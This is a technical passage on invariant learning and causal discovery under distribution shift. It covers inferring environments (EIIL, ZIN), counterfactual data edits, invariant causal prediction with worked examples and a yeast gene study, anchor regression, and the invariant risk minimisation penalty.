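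### Inferring environments with a reference model

Many datasets carry no usable record of where each example came from. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that environment labels are missing during training because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata, and privacy rules can also withhold them. Creager and colleagues try to recover a useful split from the pooled data alone. Their method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), exploits the flaws of an ordinary model:

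1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, for example by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a number q_i between 0 and 1, which is its degree of membership in environment 1. Its membership in environment 2 is 1 − q_i.
3. Weight the loss in each environment by these memberships, and compute how fast it would change if all the reference model's outputs grew slightly. The size of this gradient is a penalty for non-invariance, and it is zero when the outputs already have the best scale for that environment.
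4. Adjust the q_i to make the penalty as large as possible.
5. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant method, using the inferred environments.

If the reference model is the pooled ERM solution of the two-bit model and the loss is half the squared error, an example with output f and label y contributes a gradient of f(f − y). Every output lies strictly between −1 and 1, so this gradient is negative when f and y have the same sign and positive when they have opposite signs. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment contains all the examples the reference model classifies correctly and the other contains all its mistakes.

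That model predicts from colour, so colour always matches the label in one inferred environment and never in the other. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in both, because the errors in the two bits are independent. The relationship between colour and label therefore differs far more between the inferred environments than between the original ones.

On the coloured digits, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with them and 13.8% for ERM. The lead over IRM is about as large as the reported spread of the results, so it may not be meaningful. Creager and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its rarest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% with inferred environments and 84.6% for a method that knew the true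 groups. They call the results optimistic because they reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned with some validation data.

EIIL depends on its reference model having learned the nuisance. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the digit labels, the digit predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned the digit and did well at test. EIIL then failed because it split the images by whether the digit matched the label, which made the signal look unstable. A hand-coded colour predictor worked as a reference model at every noise level, but writing one requires already knowing the nuisance.

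### The impossibility result and auxiliary variables

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method using only pooled data can remove this dependence. It describes another process that generates exactly the same pooled data as the two-bit model, but with colour as the signal and the digit as the nuisance. The label copies the colour with 15% error in every environment, while the digit disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Averaged over the two environments, the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 15%, as in the two-bit model. The joint probabilities also match, including the 0.6375 probability that both bits are right.

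A method that sees only pooled inputs and labels cannot tell the two processes apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects pooled data in general whenever the nuisance is associated with the label. They also built both versions as image tasks and measured test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Has environment labels | Colour is the nuisance | Digit is the nuisance |
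|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that the features ordinary training relies on most are nuisance variables. This is often reasonable, but it depends on the task, and a user should be able to defend the assumption before seeing the results.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to bring in an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ assigns each example to one of K environments, in whole or in part, and may look only at Z. Training solves

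min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K, of R(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(w∘Φ) − R_k(w_k∘Φ)].

Here R is the pooled risk, R_k is the share of it that falls in inferred environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much the risk in environment k would fall if that environment had its own final layer w_k instead of the shared layer w. The function ρ is trained to split the data so that these reductions are as large as possible, and Φ has to drop the features that cause them.

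This recovers the signal, under some technical assumptions, if Z meets two conditions, and Lin and colleagues prove that both are also necessary:

- Given the signal, no split by Z reveals anything more about the label.
- For every nuisance feature, some split by Z changes its relation to the label.

In practice, Z should be neither a cause nor an effect of the label. ICP has a similar rule for U, but allows U to be a direct cause of the label if U is also a predictor. EIIL assigns each example to an environment individually, using the example's label, so its splits can reveal the label. Whether EIIL finds a harmless split depends on the reference model.

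In a simulation where the nuisance correlation changed over time, the method used time as Z and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. For house prices, Lin and colleagues used the year of construction as Z and first normalised prices within each year, which helps stop the year from predicting the target by itself. When trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones, the method had a mean squared error of 0.334, compared with 0.476 for ERM.

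A poor choice of Z lowered accuracy in a satellite task, where models trained on data from elsewhere predicted land cover types in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to climate carrying information about land cover. EIIL, which used neither, reached 64.8%. In a smile-detection task, adding more annotated attributes to Z improved the results, but one of them was "high cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so that attribute looks like an effect of the label, and including it seems to go against Lin and colleagues' own advice.

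Later methods still need an assumption to replace the missing environment labels. Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, learn the split from attributes independent of the target, and prove that this works under certain conditions on the data. The conditions are essential. In the two-bit model, whether the two bits agree is independent of the label, yet splitting by agreement gives the same 0.889 and −0.308 as splitting by colour.

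*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the data. Each is also trained to copy the other's confident mistakes on examples that the other did not train on, which pushes both towards spurious correlations. The method then uses their mistakes to define the environments. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) looks for environments in the representation of an ERM model and reports preliminary results on coloured digits. Both methods, like EIIL, rely on ordinary training to reveal the nuisance variable.

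*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checks on a finished split. One requires at least one input feature to share 0.05 nats or more of information with the environment label, on the grounds that an invariance penalty would otherwise have nothing to act on. The two-bit model is a counterexample. Each bit is +1 half the time in both training environments, so neither carries information about the environment, but the relation between colour and label differs between the environments, and a penalty can use that difference. A more useful check is whether the environment gives information about the label beyond what the inputs give, because this can indicate a disturbed mechanism.

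### Building environments by editing examples

When no available environment varies the nuisance enough, people can make one by editing examples. They keep the label if they edit only the nuisance and change it if they edit the signal. The resulting pairs of original and edited examples are called counterfactually edited data.

Accurate edits to the training data can make a special training method unnecessary. In the two-bit model, suppose an editor makes a colour-flipped copy of every pooled training image. Colour matches the label in 85% of the originals and 15% of the copies. If we treat the originals and copies as two environments, the mean label when colour is +1 is 0.7 in one and −0.7 in the other, while the mean label when digit is +1 is 0.5 in both. If we merge them, colour matches the label exactly half the time and doesn't help predict it, so ERM outputs 0.5 × X₁.

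Flipping the digit and the label while keeping the colour gives the same distribution, but the editor must also supply the new label. If the editor always writes the label that fits the new digit, the copies lack the 25% label noise of the originals. The mean label at digit +1 is then 1 in the copies and 0.5 in the originals, so the signal looks unstable.

Editing removes only the nuisances that the editor thought of. Someone who repaints the ground leaves the lighting unchanged. The editor also has to decide what else should change. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, length still predicts sentiment after an edit that swaps only the adjectives. For reasoning problems, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) builds its environments from sets of logically equivalent problems, since ordinary datasets are not grouped that way. The editor has to be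 sure that rewording a problem preserves its logic. The same requirement applies to edited pairs of answers used to train reward models.

Incomplete edits do limited harm. If the flip fails in one in five copies, colour matches the label in 57% of the merged data. For a digit of +1, ERM then outputs 0.60 or 0.39, depending on colour. A perfect edit would give 0.5 for both colours.

Edits that treat the classes differently are riskier because they can create new misleading cues. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, and an editor adds 500 copies of cow pictures with the animal pasted onto sand. Every picture with a pasted outline shows a cow, so a classifier can learn to identify cows by the outline. Text has the same problem if writers turn positive reviews into negative ones mainly by inserting "not". Editing both classes at the same rate removes much of the association between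 the outline and the class. So does adding sham edits, in which the editor cuts out an animal and pastes it onto another background of the same kind, provided the outlines look alike for cows and camels.

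## Selecting variables by invariant causal prediction

Once the environments are chosen, an analyst can use invariant causal prediction (ICP) to list which of the measured variables cause the target. In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) prove that the list is free of false causes with whatever probability the analyst chooses, such as 95%, as long as their assumption holds. However, the list often omits some causes and is sometimes empty.

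### The assumption and the procedure

The linear version assumes that there is a set S* of variables, and a vector of coefficients γ* that is zero outside S*, such that in every environment

Y = μ + Xγ* + ε.

The noise ε is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of X may change between environments in any way.

The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if no environment changes the equation for Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes. Indirect causes may not satisfy it. For example, if rain makes cars skid only by wetting the road, building a roof over the road changes the relation between rain and skidding but not the relation between a wet road and skidding.

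For a candidate set S, the null hypothesis H₀(S) is that one regression of Y on the variables in S holds in every environment. The coefficients must be the same, and the residuals must be independent of those variables and have the same distribution. ICP then works as follows:

1. Test H₀(S) at level α, such as 5%, for every subset S of the variables, including the empty set.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
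3. Report the variables that belong to every kept set. If the test rejects all sets, report none.

For the empty set, H₀ is that Y has the same distribution in every environment. If that is true, the test will probably accept the empty set, and ICP will then return no variables, whichever other sets it accepts. ICP can therefore find causes only if the environments differ in a way that changes the distribution of Y.

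### Why false causes are rare

The proof takes three lines. The set S* satisfies its null hypothesis, so a test at level α rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test keeps S*, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so the reported set Ŝ lies inside it. Hence

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With ten variables, ICP runs 1,024 tests but needs no correction for their number, because the argument relies only on the test for S*. The other 1,023 tests can be wrong in any way. As long as S* is kept, wrongly keeping one of those other sets can only shrink the intersection, and wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but never beyond S*.

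Similar reasoning gives confidence intervals for the coefficients. The analyst computes ordinary intervals at level 1 − α from the pooled data for each kept set, then takes their union. The union misses the true coefficients only if the test rejects S* or the interval for S* misses them, so it covers them with probability at least 1 − 2α.

### A worked example

Take a target Y with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

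Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η.

All variables are Gaussian with mean zero, and ε and η are independent with variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. Nothing else differs. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions give these results:

| Set S | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | H₀(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
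| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | fails |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| {X₂} | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.833 | fails |
| {X₁, X₂} | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |

When Y is regressed on X₂ alone, the coefficient is Var(Y)/(Var(Y) + 1), which changes with the variance of Y. When the regression also includes X₁, only ε remains to be predicted, and X₂ − X₁ = ε + η is a noisy measurement of ε. Since ε and η have equal variance, the best estimate of ε is half of X₂ − X₁. The remaining error is (ε − η)/2, which has variance 0.5 and does not depend on X₁, so it has the same distribution in both environments.

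ICP intersects {X₁} with {X₁, X₂} and reports {X₁}, which is correct. But someone who only wanted to predict Y would choose {X₁, X₂} from the table, since it is just as stable and has half the error.

Suppose that in environment C a worse instrument raises the variance of η to 9. The predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ still has the error (ε − η)/2, but the variance of that error rises to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. The predictor that uses X₁ alone still has an error variance of 1. The pair passed in A and B only because X₂ arose from Y in the same way in both.

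Finding causes and choosing the most predictive stable set are therefore different tasks. The pair predicts better as long as the variance of η stays below 3, and an analyst who expects only X₁ to vary has good reason to use it. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, list separate lines of research on the two tasks, including work that combines several stable regressions to improve prediction. If the training data had included environment C, both tasks would have had the answer {X₁}. The best weights in C are 0.9 for X₁ and 0.1 for X₂, so the pair would have failed the invariance test, while ICP would still have returned {X₁}.

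### Two regression tests

With real data, ICP needs a test of H₀(S). Peters and colleagues propose two.

The first is the Chow test from econometrics. For each environment e, it fits the regression on all the other environments and predicts Y in e. Let D be the vector of prediction errors. If H₀(S) holds and the noise is Gaussian, then

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² n_e) follows an F distribution with n_e and n₋e − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom.

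Here n_e is the number of observations in e, n₋e is the number in the other environments, and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from the other environments. The matrix Σ accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. ICP rejects S if the p-value for any environment e is below α divided by the number of environments.

The second test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. It doubles the smaller p-value and corrects for the number of environments. This test is faster, but it treats the fitted coefficients as exact. It extends easily to yes-or-no targets, for which the analyst fits a logistic regression and compares only the means.

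The two tests can differ greatly in power (the ability to detect a set that is not stable). In the worked example with 200 observations per environment, the set {X₂} should fail. A regression fitted in A has a residual variance of 0.667 there, but its errors in B have variance 1, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors, so the first test would usually reject {X₂}. The pooled regression has a coefficient of 0.778 and residual variances of 0.704 in A and 0.852 in B, which are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, so the second test would usually keep {X₂}. Since {X₁} and {X₂} have no variable in common, ICP would then select no variables.

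Zhang and colleagues criticize tests on residuals in general because they can miss changes in the coefficients. In an extreme case, Y equals X plus noise in one environment and −X plus noise in the other, with the same variances in both, so the pooled slope is zero and the residuals look identical. Such a failure reduces ICP's power but doesn't break its guarantee, because keeping too many sets can only shorten the list of selected variables.

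### Simulations and the yeast study

Peters and colleagues first tested ICP on random linear models under 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. They measured how often each method selected a variable that was not a cause, and how often it found the exact set of causes. ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below its 5% target, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP had the highest rate of exact recovery in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from non-Gaussian noise.

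The main test on real data used other researchers' measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. The measurements covered 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The wild-type samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. For each target gene, ICP searched for other genes whose activity affected it.

The researchers also used the deletion strains to check the predictions. If ICP named gene 5954 as a cause of gene 4710, they counted the prediction as correct when the activity of gene 4710 in the strain without gene 5954 fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its wild-type range. The deleted gene's own measured activity also had to meet this threshold, which it did in all but 38 of the 1,479 strains. To keep the check fair, they split the strains into three groups and predicted the effects of each deletion without using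 data from the group that contained it.

About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so random guessing would be correct at that rate. ICP with the second test produced eight significant predictions that could be checked against the strains, and six were correct. The other methods gave no measure of significance, so Peters and colleagues took the top eight predictions from each.

| Method | Data | Correct out of 8 |
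|---|---|---|
| ICP, first test | Both environments | 6 |
| ICP, second test | Both environments | 6 |
| Effects estimated from a causal graph (IDA) | Wild-type | 2 |
| The same, with a graph fitted to interventions as well (GIES) | Both environments | 2 |
| Strongest correlations | Wild-type | 1 |
| Strongest correlations | Both environments | 2 |

If the pairs were independent, eight random guesses would include six or more correct ones only about once in 70,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. Still, eight predictions are too few to measure ICP's accuracy precisely. The criterion also counts indirect effects, whereas ICP is meant to identify only direct ones.

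Some of the accuracy comes from steps outside the theory. Peters and colleagues expected hidden causes and nonlinear relations in these data, so they made predictions for a gene only if at least one set of variables fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01, the second test gave 21 predictions, nine of them correct. They also used a regression method to choose ten candidate causes for each gene, tested only sets of up to three, and kept only results with a single cause.

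By the same criterion, roughly 800,000 of the possible pairs count as effects. Many of these must be indirect, and the correction for testing thousands of genes was strict, but ICP clearly found only a tiny part of the network.

In a second application, Peters and colleagues asked which of 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils affect whether a pupil later earns a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. The method allows this split because the distance precedes the degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes had intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but there was no experiment to check them against.

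### When the answer is empty

ICP selects no variables if the empty set passes the invariance test, if the sets that pass have no variable in common, or if no set passes.

The two-bit model is a case of the first kind. The two labels are equally common in both training environments, so the empty set passes. The digit also passes, but colour fails, both alone and together with the digit. The intersection of the empty set and {digit} is empty, so ICP selects nothing. If the label produces the digit, this is the right answer, because the digit is an effect of the label. If the label copies the digit, ICP has missed a real cause and would need an environment with a different mix of digits to find it. In either case, a classifier should use the digit, which ICP does not select.

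The kept sets may have no variable in common when some variables nearly duplicate each other. If two sensors record the same cause, the test may keep one set containing only the first sensor and another containing only the second. The intersection is then empty, but the analyst can still conclude from these sets that one sensor or the other is needed.

More varied environments help. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes, given enough data, in each of the following cases:

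- For every variable except Y, there is an environment in which someone has set that variable alone to a value other than its usual mean.
- There are two environments, and in the second the noise in every variable except Y has changed by a random amount.
- There are two environments, and someone has intervened on a single direct cause that all the other direct causes affect directly. (This holds for all but a negligible set of coefficient values.)

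The worked example is an instance of the last case because X₁ is the only cause. Intervening on effects of Y is less useful because it only rules out those effects.

The condition about the usual mean is necessary. Let Y = U + V + ε and V = −U + δ, where U and δ have the same distribution with mean zero. Without any intervention, Y = δ + ε, and fixing U at zero does not change this. Fixing V at zero gives Y = U + ε, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test across all three environments, although U and V both cause Y.

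### Interventions on the target and hidden causes

If an environment changes the equation for Y, the invariance test rejects the set of true causes. In practice it usually rejects every other set as well, so ICP selects no variables. Changing the base rate in the two-bit model has this effect when the label produces the digit.

An analyst who suspects that this happened in a few environments can relax the hypothesis. Suppose at most one of five hospitals used a different diagnostic standard, but nobody knows which. Peters and colleagues suggest keeping a set of variables if it passes on at least one group of four hospitals. The true causes pass on the four that shared a standard, so the guarantee still holds. More sets pass under this weaker hypothesis, so the method may return fewer variables.

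Hidden causes can make ICP select the wrong variable, although the possible error is limited. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects Y, and a hidden variable H affects both X₂ and Y. Only the distribution of X₁ differs between environments. The direct cause X₂ fails the invariance test on its own, because the relationship between X₂ and H depends on how much X₁ varies. Both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, so ICP selects their shared variable, X₁, which is only an indirect cause of Y.

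Peters and colleagues prove that this is the typical error. With unlimited data, the reported variables are always direct or indirect causes of Y, never its effects. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidences such as the cancellation of U above.

They also give a version for hidden causes that do not differ between environments. It requires Y − Xγ to have the same distribution in every environment, but no longer requires it to be independent of X. The same proof gives the same guarantee. However, least squares no longer finds the right γ, so in general the analyst has to try a grid of values whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

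### Nonlinear relations and the calibration of tests

ICP does not require a linear model. In general, H₀(S) is the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment, and the proof of the guarantee is unchanged. According to Zhang and colleagues, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2018) developed nonlinear and nonparametric versions of ICP, and Kook and colleagues (2025) extended it to categorical, count and censored outcomes (such as survival times known only to exceed some value).

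The hard part is finding a test that actually rejects a true hypothesis no more than 5% of the time. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* counts how often several tests reject the true set of direct causes in simulated data with five environments. With linear relations, one natural design rejected it in 49% of runs and another in every run.

The differences between environments that make ICP work also cause these failures. Strong interventions move the inputs in each environment to a different region, and in a test that adjusts imperfectly for the inputs, this shift looks like a change in their relation with Y. The design that always rejected has to estimate the probability of each environment from the inputs, and under strong interventions the inputs nearly determine the environment.

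The paper's preferred design fits a flexible regression, groups observations with similar inputs, and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference arises by chance. Its error rates were between 6% and 9%, but it lost power, rejecting a set that wrongly included an effect of Y only 28% of the time. The guarantee of "at most α" therefore depends on how good the test is, which matters most for nonlinear relations.

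### The smallest stable set

ICP intersects the sets that pass, but one could instead pick the smallest of them. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* gives two conditions under which this recovers the direct causes exactly. The environments must make a set fail if it contains a direct or indirect effect of Y, and also if it omits a direct cause. The sets that pass are then those that contain all the direct causes and no effects, and the smallest of these is the set of direct causes.

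The worked example violates the first condition because {X₁, X₂} passes, but {X₁} is still the smallest set. If the label copies the digit, the two-bit model violates the second condition, and the smallest set is the empty set.

With unlimited data and both conditions met, the intersection gives the same answer, so the choice of rule matters only for finite samples. The paper compares both rules with linear ICP and with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, in simulations with 1,000 variables, four of which are direct causes. Overlap is the number of variables in both the true and reported sets, divided by the number in either.

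| Method | Overlap, sample size 500 | Overlap, sample size 2,000 | False causes per run, sample size 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test, smallest set | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nonlinear test, intersection | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Linear ICP | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.00 |

The smallest-set rule is fragile because one wrongly accepted set can determine the result. At a sample size of 500, the test often accepted a set containing only one irrelevant variable, and the rule returned that set. The same mistake usually made the intersection empty, which is less harmful. But the intersection rule still selected an average of 0.38 false causes per run at a sample size of 1,000, because the test sometimes rejected the true set. Linear ICP did at least as well as either nonlinear rule. These averages come from only eight random models.

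### Anchor regression and other compromises

Ordinary regression uses every variable that helps on the pooled data, whereas ICP drops a variable that it cannot show to be a cause. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, allows choices in between. When the environments serve as the anchor, it chooses the coefficients b to minimise

W(b) + γB(b).

W(b) is the variance of the residuals within environments, and B(b) is the squared mean residual in each environment, averaged across environments. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that shift from one environment to another.

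Suppose we change the worked example so that X₁ has variance 1 in both environments and the instrument for X₂ reads one unit too high in A and one unit too low in B. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the remainder. The weight on X₂ is 1/3 for ordinary regression and 0.1 for γ = 8, and it approaches zero as γ grows. The table gives the mean squared error when the instrument is off by various amounts.

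| Predictor | No shift | Squared shift of 1 (training) | Squared shift of 8 | Squared shift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 8) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| X₁ only (γ → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the predictor for each γ minimizes the worst-case error over squared shifts of up to γ, so an analyst who can bound future shifts can choose γ to match. Zhang and colleagues therefore class anchor regression as a method for robust prediction rather than for finding causes. Anchor regression responds only to shifts in means. In the original example, where only the variance of X₁ changes, every residual mean is zero, so all values of γ give the same predictor, 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂.

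Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, propose another compromise. They minimize the pooled squared error plus a penalty on the size of each coefficient. The penalty is larger for variables whose inclusion could make predictions vary more between environments. With no penalty the method is ordinary regression, and under certain conditions on the data, a strong enough penalty gives the causal solution. Intermediate penalties keep some of the predictive power that a strictly invariant method loses.

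### The cost of the search

The number of sets doubles with each additional variable, so 30 variables give about a billion. Peters and colleagues save time by starting with the empty set and stopping as soon as the kept sets have no variable in common. This helps only when the answer is empty, because ICP has to go through all the sets to get a non-empty answer.

One remedy is to screen the candidate causes first and limit the size of the sets. In the yeast study, ten candidates and sets of up to three gave 176 sets per target gene. With all the other genes as candidates and the same size limit, there would have been about 39 billion. But if the screening drops a true cause, or if there are more true causes than the limit allows, ICP never tests the true set and the proof of its guarantee no longer applies. If the screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee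 weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

Gu and colleagues prove that finding an invariant set of variables is NP-hard, even when there are only two environments and all variances and covariances are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. A set counts as invariant here if its regression coefficients are the same in both environments and not all zero. Checking a given set takes only two small regressions, but no fast method can find an invariant set in general unless P = NP.

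The proof translates 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, into the problem of finding stable sets. A fast method for finding stable sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Finding stable sets remains hard even when the environments uniquely determine the causal coefficients.

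Ordinary variable selection is similarly hard, but the lasso usually predicts well even when it picks the wrong variables. Gu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no fast method for invariant prediction can achieve even a reasonable prediction error. This does not rule out methods that are fast on most real problems or under extra assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues take that route, scoring each set by how much its regression coefficients and error differ between environments. For each variable k, they then find the lowest score among the sets without k. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, every stable set must contain k, so k must be a cause. This matches ICP's intersection, because a variable belongs to every kept set exactly when the test rejects all the sets without it.

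In the worked example, the sets without X₁ are the empty set and {X₂}. The error differs between the environments for both sets, and the coefficient also differs for {X₂}, so the method selects X₁. It does not select X₂ because {X₁}, which excludes X₂, is perfectly stable.

Zhang and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, here whether to include each variable. A standard solver splits the problem on these choices and discards a group of sets once it proves that none beats the best set found so far. If it stops early, it reports how far from optimal its best set might be. These guarantees matter because overlooking a stable set without k would lead to k being wrongly selected as a cause.

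A faster search does not make the environments more informative, and Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, warns against confusing the two. If at least one stable set omits a variable, that variable stays off the list however good the solver is. Better scores and solvers can still make better use of the available data. In simulations and on data from a controlled physical system, Zhang and colleagues found more true causes than ICP did while keeping false ones within the chosen limit. Their guarantee is weaker than that of the Chow test with Gaussian noise because it holds only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows.

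## Learning a representation by invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) can't be applied to raw photographs or sentences, because single pixels and words are not plausible causes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for stability in a learned representation instead. Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small example in which ICP fails even with well-chosen variables, because the amount of noise in the target varies.

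### A cause that ICP rejects

Their Example 1 has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂, of the target Y:

X₁ = Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y = X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ = Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The second number in each bracket is a variance, and the noise terms are independent. In environment A, σ² is 10, and in environment B it is 20. With unlimited data, least squares gives these results:

| Variables used | Weights in A | Weights in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B |
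|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in every environment, but ICP rejects it because the variance of its errors doubles. With unlimited data, ICP also rejects every other set and reports nothing. With 1,000 observations from each environment, the small differences in the last two rows are hard to detect, so ICP's tests would usually keep both sets that contain X₂, and ICP would wrongly report X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. This doesn't contradict ICP's guarantee, which assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment.

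The regression on X₁ alone is stable but has large errors. A regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a coefficient of 15/16 and has error variances of 0.92 and 0.96, less than a tenth of those from X₁ alone. Reweighting the environments only moves the coefficient on X₂ between 10/11 and 20/21. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst error among the training environments is equivalent to reweighting them, so it can't recover the regression on X₁ alone either.

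The regression on X₁ alone predicts better than the pooled regression if σ² falls below about 0.88, or if someone interferes with X₂. For example, if a broken instrument always reports X₂ = 1,000,000, the pooled regression is useless, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected. The environments in the example can change the equation for X₂ in any way, so every linear predictor that gives X₂ any weight has unbounded worst-case risk.

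### The two-level problem

IRM looks for a representation Φ and a final layer w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all final layers w̄, for every training environment e.

The constraint holds if a separate analyst in each environment, given the representation Φ and allowed to retrain the final layer on local data alone, could not improve on the shared w. If Φ keeps the colour of the ground, the analyst in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass will rely on green more than the analyst in the country where 80% do, so no shared w is best for both.

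The first line then selects the pair with the lowest total risk among those that satisfy the constraint, which rules out useless constant predictors. Without the constraint, the problem is ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

For square loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), the best final layer outputs the mean target given Φ(X). The constraint therefore requires these means to agree wherever the values of Φ(X) overlap, so IRM accepts X₁ in Example 1 even though the noise changes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) notes that some later methods require the whole distribution of the target given Φ(X) to be the same. Those methods would reject X₁, as ICP does.

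In 2026, Lopez-Paz still uses Example 1 to argue that searching for invariance can recover the process that generates the target. The argument still depends on nuisance correlations varying between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, calls this assumption crucial.

The representation must also be flexible enough to express the stable relation. Suppose Y = X², where X is the only cause of Y and is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. A model that can square its input predicts Y perfectly in every environment. But if Φ and w must be linear with no constant term, the best weight on X is zero in every environment, and IRM returns a predictor that ignores the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues infer that invariance is more likely to succeed with high-capacity models.

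### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Checking the constraint directly would mean training a final layer to convergence in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that a computer can calculate in one pass. Their training objective becomes

Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e. The number λ sets the price of violating the constraint. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM.

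A soft penalty also works better with finite data. Averages from two samples differ at least slightly, even for the true signal, so an exact constraint may rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitate sampling error by shifting the error rates in three environments of the two-bit model by no more than 0.005. Only the constant predictor 0 then satisfies an exact constraint on the scale of its outputs.

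**Distance between final layers.** For square loss and a linear w, the best final layer in environment e has a formula:

w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e. To see why it fails, take Example 1 with Φ = (X₁, cX₂) and w = (1, 0). The final layer reads only the first coordinate, so the prediction is always X₁, while c controls how much of X₂ remains in the representation. We want training to push c to zero. The squared distance is

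(σ²/(σ² + 1))² × (1 + 1/c²),

which explodes as c shrinks, because a local analyst compensates for a small cX₂ with a huge weight. At exactly c = 0 there is nothing to multiply and the distance drops to zero. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it would increase c and never find that isolated point. (The paper states that this penalty approaches zero for large c. By the formula it levels off, at about 0.83 for σ² = 10, but the slope still leads the wrong way.)

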